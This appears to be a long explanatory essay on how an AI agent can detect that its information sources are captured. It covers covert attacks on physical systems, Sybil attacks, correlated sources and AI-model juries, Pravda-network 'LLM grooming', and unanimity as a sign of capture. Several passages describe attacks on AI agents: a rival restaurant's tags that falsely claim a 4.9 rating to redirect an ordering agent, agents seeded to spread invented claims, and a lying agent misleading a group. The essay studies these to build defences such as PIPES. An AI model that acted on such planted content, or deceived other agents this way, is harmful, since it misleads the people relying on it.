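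This is a *covert attack*. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2019) describes the general version, in which the attacker uses a model of the plant to calculate how the interference affects the readings and removes that effect from each one. The readings then have exactly the same probability distribution as in normal operation. An attacker who can also read the commands can instead ignore the true readings and simulate an uncompromised plant's responses, including the effect of the watermark.

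Encrypting the commands prevents the second method as long as the secret watermark is unpredictable. Weerakkody and colleagues show that if a weak random number generator produces the watermark, an insider could use past commands and readings to recover the generator's settings and then predict every future watermark.

### Changing the plant as well

A covert attacker needs an accurate model of the plant, so the defender can keep changing the plant, which is called a *moving-target defence*. For example, the defender could add a second sensor that multiplies the plant's state by a secret factor, which changes at every step. To hide adding 5 to the state, an attacker must subtract 5 from the first sensor's reading and 5 times the secret factor from the second's. If the factor is 1.3 and the attacker guesses 1, the second reading is off by 1.5, which the operator can detect.

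Griffioen and colleagues consider three designs. In the first, the operator switches the plant between several modes. In the second, the operator attaches an extra system that the plant's state affects, such as an electrical circuit with variable parts. The third is meant to counter attackers who try to learn the secret parameters from the readings. It adds a distortion to the extra sensors that is close to zero in normal operation but becomes large and unpredictable when someone pushes the plant off course. A secret number, called a seed, determines all the changes and must be protected like a cryptographic key.

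Weerakkody and colleagues tested the extra system on their simulated water tanks. An attacker who knew all the secret parameters could add 5 volts to the pump controls and remain undetected. An attacker who knew only the parameters' probabilities was easy to detect after adding 0.2 volts. The second attacker did not try to learn the parameters during the attack, though the researchers expected this to help little when the parameters change at every step.

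A moving target thus deprives the attacker of the knowledge of the plant that Pasqualetti and colleagues' undetectable attacks rely on. But Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* that operators need either a plant whose behaviour they can change or an extra system with secure access to the plant's true state.

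### The captured Dutch agents

Secret checks are of little use if nobody acts when they fail. During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents and weapons into occupied countries. From 1942 to 1944, in an operation known as the Englandspiel ("England game"), German counter-intelligence officers in the Netherlands used captured SOE radios and codes to send messages to London in the agents' names. SOE responded by sending more agents and supplies, which the Germans seized on arrival. They caught more than 50 agents this way and executed most of them.

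SOE had prepared for captured radios by giving each operator a secret security check, such as a deliberate spelling mistake at an agreed place in every message. Huub Lauwers, the first Dutch operator the Germans used, left out the check to warn London that he was a prisoner, but London carried on as before.

Leo Marks ran SOE's codes office, which spent much of its time on messages that frightened or hurried agents had garbled. In a memoir published in 1998, he recalled that the Dutch messages were never garbled, so he suspected the agents were not working under normal conditions. He described sending a deliberately faulty message that a lone agent should have been unable to decode. The other side replied without asking for a repeat, which suggested that skilled codebreakers were helping. In another story, a British operator signed off with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as German operators did,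 and the other side automatically answered "HH".

The captured radios and the missed warnings are well documented, but the accounts of the tests depend much more on what people remembered decades later. If the "HH" story is true, it was an excellent test, because the German operator had no time to think and answered out of habit.

Headquarters had some reason to discount the missing security checks, because free agents forgot them too. If one free operator in ten never used the check, even an endless run of missing checks could multiply the odds of capture by at most ten. But the Germans often caught radio operators. If the prior probability of capture was one in five, multiplying the odds by ten raises it to about 71%, which was more than enough to justify holding back the next agents until someone had investigated.

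Historians also blame the organisation. The Dutch section believed it was building a successful network and had a strong motive to explain the warnings away, while the few people with doubts had little power to stop the flights. The Germans encouraged this belief by reporting successes and staging some sabotage. When two captured agents escaped in 1943 and reached Switzerland, the Germans radioed London that the two now worked for the Gestapo, and the British locked them up when they arrived in England.

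### Questions an AI agent can ask

An AI agent can't add noise to a supplier's machinery, but it can ask the supplier questions. A question works like a watermark if an honest source can answer it correctly and an adversary can't. Engineers can calculate how a simple plant should respond to a test signal, though *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that the calculation is harder for nonlinear systems. No equation predicts how an honest supplier will answer an email, so the case for using questions is an argument by analogy. The experiments on machinery don't show how well questions would work.

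The easiest test is to ask something the agent already knows. Suppose the manufacturer has bought bolts from another firm for years. The purchasing agent can look that firm up in the database that lists the new valve supplier. If the entry is wrong, the database is unreliable, though the cause may be an honest mistake. The agent learns very little from a correct entry, because the fraudster may have mounted a covert attack by copying a genuine database and adding one false firm. The agent could then check a thousand familiar firms without finding an error.

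Private facts make better questions because the adversary can't copy the answers from a public source. If a caller claims to represent the bolt supplier, the agent can ask how many boxes the manufacturer returned in March. A correct answer suggests that the caller has access to the supplier's records, but a thief might too. The agent can't ask a new supplier this kind of question because they have no shared history.

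The agent could also watch for changes in how a source behaves, but only if it knew how the source behaved before the capture. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) has the same limit. It deals with physical systems whose parameters the operator has to learn, and it assumes that no attack happens while the operator is learning them.

### Questions nobody could prepare for

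The agent can call the valve firm's three past customers and ask each which side of the firm's building has the loading bay. If all three are liars who can't confer and each picks one of the four sides at random, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 16. Honest customers may have forgotten or never visited, so disagreement doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to ask more questions.

This test worked better when a fraudster needed three people and time to rehearse. Now one language model can answer all three calls and keep a record of the details it invents so that it can repeat them. It can invent a detail such as a loading bay about as quickly as an honest customer can remember one. The adversary can therefore answer most of these surprise questions with almost no effort, so consistent answers to them are weak evidence of honesty.

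A surprising question is more useful if an independent channel can confirm the answer. The agent could ask a customer for the consignment number of a delivery, then check it with the haulage company using contact details it already had. The agent should also pick its questions with a random number generator. If it picks them itself, a fraudster could run the same model many times and prepare answers to the ones it asks most often.

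### Results the agent can check itself

If a tool reports that 10,403 is 101 times 103, the agent can multiply the numbers itself instead of trusting the tool. Similarly, a proof-checking program can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, regardless of who wrote it. Checking such results can be much easier than producing them, as with Bitcoin's proof of work. But a correct proof shows only that its theorem is true. It can't establish physical facts, such as whether a valve factory exists, and the sender can still lie about everything the theorem doesn't cover.

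An agent can use a checksum to detect changes to a record of ordinary facts, such as a supplier list. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. If the manufacturer gave the agent the list's checksum before the work began, the agent can recalculate the code and see whether the list has changed since. A match doesn't show that the original list was accurate. It also doesn't rule out forgery if the checksum arrived with the file, because a fraudster can calculate a new one for a forged list.

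The agent must run these checks on a computer the adversary doesn't control. If it sends the file to a captured tool and asks whether the checksum matches, the tool can falsely return "yes".

Replay attacks are possible here too. Suppose the government's company register signs its entries with a cryptographic key, and another fraudster trades through a real firm that officials struck off the register in May. The fraudster can show the agent the firm's genuine April entry, which has a valid signature. To prevent this, the agent can send the register a new random number and insist on a signed reply containing both the number and the firm's current entry. Cryptographers call this number a nonce, and Weerakkody and colleagues describe the physical watermark as a nonce for machinery.

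A fraudster could answer familiar questions truthfully and lie only about this firm. The signed reply prevents that because it covers the entry the agent needs to check. The register would have to offer such a service, and the agent would need a genuine copy of the register's public key from before the capture. The fraudster could still block the reply.

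## How can an agent tell that many sources are really one?

An agent that finds forty sources for a claim may have found one person using forty names. Because names are easy to invent, the agent learns little by counting sources. It learns more by working out how often they make the same mistakes and where each of them got the claim.

### Why false identities are hard to rule out

Many computer networks protect themselves by storing a file on several machines, or by asking several machines the same question and taking the majority answer. This assumes that most of the machines belong to honest people. In a Sybil attack, one party creates enough identities to become the majority. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a large network can't realistically rule this out unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Without one, preventing the attack would require everyone to have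 nearly equal resources and to test every identity at the same moment.

The result holds even if every message arrives and encryption works, because a computer still knows a distant party only through messages. Two identities can show that they belong to different parties only by doing something together that one party couldn't do alone. For example, the computer could send each identity a puzzle that takes a lot of calculation and accept only those that answer in time. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the computer sends the puzzles one after another, the attacker can solve each in turn and pass as any number of participants. The purchasing agent made the same mistake if it called the valve firm's three past customers one after another instead of keeping them on the line together.

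Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones makes false identities easier to create. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the resources for only one identity can show a different one to each group of three participants if the groups run their tests at different times. In a network with 300 honest participants, this produces 100 false identities.

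### Authorities and fees

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate the attack completely. But the authority must give each person or organisation exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no way to ensure that. A government's company register, for instance, can confirm that ten firms exist, but one person may own all ten. An agent that uses the register to count independent suppliers should therefore compare the firms' owners and directors.

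A network that treats each internet address as one participant implicitly relies on the authority of the organisations that hand out addresses. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) points out that attackers can steal addresses or take over thousands of other people's computers. They can also get past the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out programs, by reposting them on their own site for visitors to solve. A record of good behaviour doesn't help much either, since false identities can behave well until the attack.

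Another defence is to make each identity expensive. Suppose registering a firm and giving it a convincing website costs $500. Ten firms would then cost $5,000, which would deter someone posting fake restaurant reviews but not the valve fraudster. Fees also drive away honest users.

### Networks of friends

SybilGuard tries to use friendships in place of an authority. An attacker can create any number of false identities and link them to one another, but has to persuade real people to befriend them. If few real people do, only a few links join the false identities to the rest of the network.

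Each user follows a fixed random rule, so that a route arriving from one friend always leaves towards the same other friend. To check a stranger, a user sees whether routes that start from the two of them meet. Routes from honest users usually do. Routes from false identities first have to cross one of the few friendships between the attacker and an honest user, and routes that cross the same friendship in the same direction merge. This lets SybilGuard limit the number of false identities that an honest user accepts to

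$$g\times w,$$

where $g$ is the number of friendships between attackers and honest users and $w$ is the length of the routes. In a network of a million users, $w$ is about 2,000. An attacker who befriends ten honest users can therefore get at most 20,000 identities accepted, however many the attacker creates.

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) tested the assumption behind such methods on about 660,000 fake accounts from Renren, then China's largest social network. More than 70% of the fakes had no link to any other fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 accounts, which had about 135,000 links to one another and 9.8 million to real users. The links between fakes seem to have been accidental, since the attackers' software looked for popular users to befriend and some fakes had become popular.

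The attackers succeeded because many people on Renren accepted friend requests from strangers. Real users accepted only 26% of the fakes' requests, but the fakes sent a great many. *SybilFrame* (2015) describes a similar weakness on Twitter, where some real users followed back anyone who followed them. These findings don't refute SybilGuard's mathematics, because SybilGuard counts only strong ties, such as those between relatives or colleagues who have agreed a password by telephone. Accepting a friend request creates a much weaker tie. A link from one website to another can be weaker still, so an agent shouldn't treat a supplier as established just because many sites link to it.

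Renren had more success by watching what accounts did. Fakes sent friend requests far more often than real users, and the people they befriended rarely knew each other. A simple rule used these signs, along with the share of an account's requests that were accepted, to classify about 99% of 2,000 test accounts correctly. Renren then used the method to find and ban about 100,000 fakes in six months. The rule worked on attackers who had no reason to avoid it, but any who learned of it could have sent fewer requests.

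### What correlated sources are worth

Sources can be separate parties and still add little, because they make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ sources each estimate a quantity, with errors that have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $r$ between pairs. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

If the errors were independent, $m$ sources would give a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of sources:

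$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For 100 sources with $r=0.2$, the effective number of sources is 100 divided by 20.8, or about 4.8. Adding more sources hardly helps, because it can never exceed $1/r$, which here is 5.

| Sources | $r=0$ | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

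An agent might try to check a claim by asking several AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as only 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of equally accurate but independent models would have been right about 94% of the time.

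Better models don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

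Sometimes the right answer is present but outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The formula assumes that the agent gives every source equal weight. Suppose 95 of 100 websites copy one article and the other five are independent. The average correlation is about 0.90, and the effective number of sources is 1.1. But an agent that spots the copying can count the 95 as one source and have six independent sources. It therefore learns more from finding out who copied whom than from calculating an average.

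The agent also needs to know $r$. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it, because accurate sources also agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of questions with trusted answers. This works for ordinary mistakes, but an adversary can defeat it. A fraudster's ten websites could make small, unrelated errors on every question the agent can check and give the same false answer on the one that matters. Their measured correlation would be close to zero, but on that question they would effectively be one source.

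### Traces of a common hand

Disinformation investigators look for signs that seemingly separate outlets work together. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes a general method of linking accounts that behave unexpectedly alike, for example by sharing the same content or hashtags or posting at nearly the same time. Two unconnected accounts that each post ten times a day at random times will post in the same minute about twice a month. If they do so sixty times in a month, chance is a poor explanation. But both may be responding to the same news, so the fair comparison is with other accounts that cover the same events.

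Near-identical text and shared hosting also have innocent explanations. Honest newspapers print the same news agency reports, and thousands of small businesses rent space on the same servers. These signs are stronger evidence when several coincide. Even innocent copying can reduce the number of independent sources. If ten newspapers print the same agency report, the agent has only one source for the claims in it.

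A pro-Russian network called Portal Kombat, or the Pravda network, left all these traces. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, identified at least 193 sites that produced no original content. According to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), the sites automatically repost and translate material from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels.

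The Insider reports that five of the sites, aimed at Western countries, published more than 150,000 articles between 23 June and 19 September 2023. That is roughly 340 per site per day, far more than a small newsroom could write. The sites shared an internet address on a server in Russia and had the same page code, layout, sections and external links. DFRLab also cites technical evidence connecting the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

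If all 193 sites carry a claim from one Telegram channel, the agent has one source for it. The shared server is a useful warning, but the agent would still count one source if it traced each article back to the channel, even if the sites used 193 different servers.

### Did the network corrupt AI chatbots?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 34% of answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no substantive response in 18% (infoDOCKET, 2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had already warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The network's scale fits that theory, since the Alliance for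 Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, instead attribute chatbots' citations of Kremlin-linked sites to "data voids", subjects on which credible sources have published little. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to the University of Technology Sydney's site (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked sites.

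The two studies measured different things. NewsGuard picked stories that the network was known to have spread, which should produce a higher rate than a broader selection of Kremlin-linked stories. Both samples were small, and neither shows how often chatbots repeat the network's claims in everyday use.

The explanations are also compatible. Lawfare describes both gaps in coverage and deliberate seeding as causes of chatbot errors. A gap leaves room for a false story, but someone still has to write it. The low rates found by Alyukov and colleagues are good evidence that flooding the web doesn't work well where credible coverage exists, but they don't rule out that someone tried.

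An agent can compare Reuters with a Pravda site when a search about a major battle returns both, but if a search for an obscure rumour returns only Pravda sites, the agent is captured on that question. An agent should therefore be more cautious when all the coverage of a claim comes from outlets it doesn't know, even if there are dozens of them.

### The same story in different words

Text matching worked well when campaigns copied and pasted. Now a language model can turn "The firm has shipped valves since 2014 and never missed a deadline" into "In business for over ten years, they always deliver on time." The two sentences make much the same claim but have no words in common.

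Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, review attacks that keep a false claim but change its style, tone or signs of credibility until detectors miss it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns of groups of AI-controlled accounts that remember their assigned identities, vary what they write and adapt to replies. Detectors look for accounts that are too similar to be independent, and these accounts would not look that similar. *TeleTwin* cites an experiment in which detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy on a simulated network of AI-driven bots.

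A campaign can also easily vary its posting times and servers, but it is harder to hide that the sources rest on the same few facts. An agent can reduce each text to its claims, such as "founded in 2014", and compare those instead of the wording. It can then ask how each source could have learned them. A real customer can point to a delivery that the haulage company will confirm, while a site that only repeats the founding year gives the agent nothing more to check.

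### Sources that warn against other sources

Some sources teach their audience to reject correction. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes echo chambers, where this happens, from epistemic bubbles. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear other views, much as an eclipsed computer is cut off from honest peers. Hearing those views can be enough to burst the bubble. People in an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, so hearing other views may not help. If the group's leaders predicted that outsiders would attack them, each attack seems to prove the leaders right.

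Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) examines how a single speaker can discredit contrary evidence in advance. The speaker makes a claim and warns that the listener will soon meet evidence against it, but says that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. A listener who reasonably trusts the speaker on the claim seems to have reason to trust the warning too. When the contrary evidence arrives, the listener is expecting it and doesn't change their mind.

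Suppose the valve firm's website says, "The company register has lost our entry, so please ignore it." The agent should consider how likely genuine and invented firms are to post this notice. If it simply accepts the notice, it will expect a missing entry whether the firm is genuine or not, and will learn nothing when it finds one. In the earlier example, the register lacked one in 200 genuine suppliers and 95 in 100 invented ones. Suppose half the missing firms in each group post such a notice, and no other firms do. Then 0.25% of genuine firms and 47.5% of invented ones have both the notice and a missing entry. The likelihood ratio is still 190, the same as without the notice.

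The warning is a weak clue, because honest sources give warnings too. Banks tell customers to expect calls from impostors, and doctors tell patients about false cures online. Nguyen and Begby give philosophical arguments, not counts of how often honest and dishonest sources give such warnings, so an agent has no measured likelihood ratio. It can still look at what the recipient is told to do. A bank that says "hang up and call the number on your card" directs the customer to an independent channel, while the valve firm's notice steers the agent away from one.

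If a source goes out of its way to dismiss a particular channel, such as a register, the agent should check that channel first, because an adversary who controlled it wouldn't need to discredit it.

### Claims that outlive their author

Groups of AI agents can turn one false source into many without using false identities. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one agent instructed to promote a false claim among five honest ones. They wrote 540 such claims, all about invented things. In each round, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private notes. The promoter published an article supporting the claim every round, and so did any honest agent that had come to believe it.

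When asked directly, without messages or search results, the ten models tested accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds in the group, the honest agents accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. If all five honest agents believe a claim in some round, the web gains six more articles supporting it. A search then appears to find several authors, but they all depend on one invention.

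In another test with two small models, the researchers removed the promoter halfway through. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. The articles and the agents' notes remained, and the agents kept citing them.

The experiment was close to capture, because the web's original pages never mentioned the invented things. Marking those pages as official reduced acceptance only from 84.4% to 83.4%, perhaps because they contained nothing that contradicted the claim. A reminder to think independently reduced it to 79.7%, articles refuting the specific claim to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent to 27.8%. Yu and colleagues also cite a real case from China in 2026, in which paid services filled the web with articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants recommended it.

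Agents can also be misled when the truth is available. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents 120 puzzles about where an object ends up after people move it around. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to find the answer. When all five were honest, a majority voted for the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When one agent that had seen the last move lied about it, this fell to 14.2%. Both figures count only the other four agents' votes.

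A second agent had also seen the last move and reported it truthfully, but by the final round the remaining three agents adopted the lie in 71% of their statements and the true report in only 25%. Among agents whose messages drew on only one of the two reports, the false report had been relayed 2.7 steps on average, compared with 1.3 for the true report.

With one of the three models, Yan and colleagues had the liar leave after a single statement, before the discussion began. The other four agents found the truth in 37 of 120 runs, compared with 93 when the departing agent said nothing useful. When three observers who had seen none of the moves joined the discussion, the number of wrong majorities fell by 90%, but the group became less decisive and was no better at finding the truth. A captured agent might benefit from such caution, since leaving a question open often does less harm than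 acting on a lie.

Yan and colleagues recommend that agents separate first-hand evidence from repetition. To do this, an agent could attach the original source to every claim it passes on, and a group could then count sources instead of messages. If four agents repeated "A saw the last move", the group would still count it as one report. This works only if agents record the original source accurately, and an agent can still lie about having seen something.

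### Checking who may say what

The defence in *PIPES* applies this idea to tool results. Suppose a customer asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. The top restaurant is rated 4.5, but a rival rated 3.9 writes in its own description tags that the platform has updated its rating to 4.9. The tags contain no command, so a guard that looks for injected instructions may let them through, and the agent orders from the rival.

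*PIPES* screens each result before the agent reads it. It divides the result into parts and records who can write each part and what kind of information belongs there. A restaurant's tags, for example, may describe its food but not set the platform's ratings. A language model then flags any part that goes beyond its role or contradicts a more trusted part. In the experiments, the system deleted whatever it flagged. For emails and web pages, which can contain almost anything, the check also depends on why the agent opened them. If the agent is looking for a login code from GitHub, a message from someone else that claims to supply one fails the check.

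The researchers tested 195 attacks on agents that handled deliveries, travel bookings, shopping, software projects and everyday tasks. The attacker had up to ten attempts at each and could read the reasoning of the defence, PIPES, after every failure. Averaged over six sets of tasks, PIPES reduced successful attacks from 84.7% to 2.3% for an agent running Gemma 4 31B and from 21.6% to 1.1% for one running GPT-5.6 Luna. Performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly. On the three sets about deliveries, local services and travel, a filter that looks for injected instructions let 19% of attacks on the Gemma agent succeed, compared with 3% for PIPES. But the same Gemma model was used for both attack and defence, so a stronger attacker might do better.

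PIPES checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. The researchers didn't test it against attacks that coordinate several sources or compromise a whole tool. The valve fraudster does both, and puts the false founding year in the database field where a founding year belongs. PIPES would flag nothing unless the agent also had a more trusted source that disagreed, such as the company register.

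## When is agreement too good to be true?

The valve fraudster's website, database and customers agree on everything, which honest sources rarely do. Perfect agreement can therefore be a sign of capture, but the agent can only use it as evidence if it knows how often honest sources disagree.

### The Roman pot

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through the mathematics using an imaginary clay pot dug up in Britain. The pot is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element on purpose. These pots test positive 90% of the time, and half of them are Italian.

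Imagine a million such pots. The table shows how many of each kind would test positive every time.

| Tests, all positive | Ordinary British | Ordinary Italian | Treated British | Treated Italian | Share that are British |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 83,195 | 1,203 | 2,952 | 2,952 | 95.4% |
| 10 | 13,983 | 3 | 1,743 | 1,743 | 90.0% |
| 20 | 395 | 0 | 608 | 608 | 62.3% |

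The first few positive results eliminate most of the ordinary Italian pots, so confidence in a British origin rises. After five tests, hardly any of those are left. Further positive results mainly eliminate ordinary British pots, which should have failed a test by now, and leave the treated ones, so confidence falls back towards 50%.

In general, let $e$ be the test's error rate, $c$ the share of treated pots and $f$ the chance that a treated pot tests positive. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a British origin after $n$ positive results and no negative ones:

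$$P(\text{British}\mid n)=\frac{(1-c)(1-e)^n+c f^n}{(1-c)\left[(1-e)^n+e^n\right]+2c f^n}.$$

Without treated pots, $c$ is zero and the probability that the pot is British climbs steadily towards 1. When some pots are treated, mixed results can be more convincing than perfect ones. A pot that tests positive fourteen times out of twenty has a 99.8% probability of being British, because a treated pot would almost never fail six tests.

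The fall to 50% depends on treated pots being equally common in both countries. If 80% of them were British, confidence would settle at 80%. If the test still worked slightly on treated pots, confidence would dip and then recover as the results accumulated.

A hidden failure also limits how much repetition can reduce error. Gunn and colleagues consider a program that checks whether a number is prime. Each round wrongly passes a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should leave a negligible chance of error. But a stray memory fault could make the program accept every number, and they put the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion after a month of running. The test's own chance of error falls to about that level after 21 rounds, so the other 43 add almost nothing. An agent that keeps querying the same database faces the same limit.

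### Witnesses who all pick the same person

Gunn and colleagues applied the model to police line-ups. They took their error rates from an experiment with staged crimes, in which witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked somebody. If those picks are spread evenly over six people, each witness has a 13% chance of choosing an innocent suspect. Gunn and colleagues then assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not.

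If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at 93.8% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% after thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also titled *Too good to be true*, found the mathematics interesting but didn't believe the result for line-ups. He pointed out that the paper has no data on real line-ups, and suspected that its conclusion depended heavily on assuming independence. He is right that the percentages shouldn't guide a court. The 1% and 90% are guesses, and as Gunn and colleagues acknowledge, police might run the line-up properly for some witnesses and badly for others. The general point still holds if honest errors are independent, because any failure that produces agreement regardless of the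 truth will eventually become the more likely explanation.

Gunn and colleagues also cite the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that is said to have acquitted defendants whom all 23 judges condemned. Under their assumptions about judges' errors, a unanimous verdict implies a 59% probability of guilt, and a vote of 20 to 3 implies 99%. But a commenter under Gelman's post argued that the rule was meant to keep the court open to new evidence. The passage Gunn and colleagues quote supports the commenter, because it explains the rule by the need to wait a day for new points in the defendant's favour.

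### A hundred sources, one answer

Suppose an agent asks $n$ sources a yes-or-no question. If the sources are honest, each is right 90% of the time, and they err independently. If an adversary has captured them, they always agree. The prior probability of capture is 1 in 1,000. The chance that $n$ honest sources all agree is about $0.9^n$, so unanimous agreement multiplies the odds of capture by about $1/0.9^n$.

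| Unanimous answers | Chance if the sources are honest | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.003% | about 37,600 | 97% |

If captured answers are right half the time, a unanimous answer is 99.9% likely to be right with ten sources, 92% with fifty and 51% with a hundred. The probability should fall further, because few adversaries would capture every source to spread a true answer. If 95% of captured answers are false, a unanimous answer from a hundred sources is about 7% likely to be right.

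An agent rarely has a hundred sources, but it can ask five customers for ten details each, giving them fifty chances to make a mistake. Those fifty answers are as useful as fifty sources only if the mistakes are independent, and they may not be. For example, a customer who has the paperwork to hand will get all ten details right.

Agreement among a few sources on a single detail is weak evidence of capture. If honest sources give a firm's founding year correctly 95% of the time, five of them will all be right 77% of the time. Their agreement therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in favor of capture, which raises a 1% suspicion of the valve supplier to 1.3%.

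Gunn and colleagues recommend that a decision rule based on agreement have an upper limit as well as a lower one. A fraudster who knows about the limit can stay below it by supplying five references instead of fifty.

### When honest sources agree

In an interview for Nelson (2016), *Research reveals the problem with 'overwhelming evidence'*, Derek Abbott, one of the paper's authors, gave an example where unanimity is no cause for concern. If a million people look at a row of bananas with one apple in it, they will all point to the same apple. The number of unanimous answers it takes to make capture more likely than not therefore depends on how often honest sources err. With the same prior of 1 in 1,000, it is:

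| Each honest source is right | Unanimous answers needed |
|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 20 |
| 90% | 66 |
| 99% | 688 |
| 99.9% | 6,904 |

An agent can estimate the error rate by asking similar sources about firms it already knows about. It should choose questions of similar difficulty, because a source that always gets a firm's country right may often get the number of employees wrong.

Honest sources may also agree because they share a cause of error. A commenter on Gelman's post noted that one striking feature of a suspect's face could lead every witness to identify the same wrong person without any misconduct. Sources that copy one another, like the correlated sources discussed earlier, can also agree on the same error.

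This possibility greatly changes the result. Suppose that on 5% of questions, honest sources all give the same answer for some innocent reason. The chance of honest unanimity then never falls below 5%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20. After a hundred unanimous answers, the probability of capture is about 2% instead of 97%. Because Gelman's doubt about independence makes this much difference, an agent shouldn't conclude from unanimity alone that it is captured unless it has good reason to think its sources are independent.

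An AI model's answers can often be unanimous without anyone having manipulated them. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers from one model to each of a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions. Independent answers would agree that often only if each were right about 94% of the time, and then all eight would almost never be wrong together. But 100 of the 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong, as were 79% of the unanimous answers on a set of expert-level questions.

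Different models can also all give the same wrong answer because their errors are correlated. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models calculated an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram, because all four followed the same convention. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for such agreement. The question may lead most attempts to the same wrong answer, or the attempts may depend on one another in some further way.

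Counting votes can't distinguish a sound consensus from a shared mistake, so Wang and colleagues also checked whether the eight explanations behind the votes supported one another. They then searched for evidence against the agreed answer and asked the model again. The model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A captured agent can't rely on this method, because the adversary also controls the search for contrary evidence.

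### Numbers that barely move

Real measurements vary, and people who invent numbers often make them vary too little. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 daily deaths from Covid-19. *Underdispersion* (Kobak, 2022) compared these figures with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen in a day if each happens independently. Its variance equals its mean, so the variance of the daily deaths should have been about 795, but it was 10.6. Only seven of a million simulated weeks had a variance that low.

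Genuine death counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because outbreaks cause clusters and offices close at weekends. In the same week, the variance of the American figures was more than 130,000. Kobak screened 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks and found persistent underdispersion (too little variation) in the reported deaths of 17. It appeared in 82 of 85 Russian regions and in none of the 60 American health jurisdictions.

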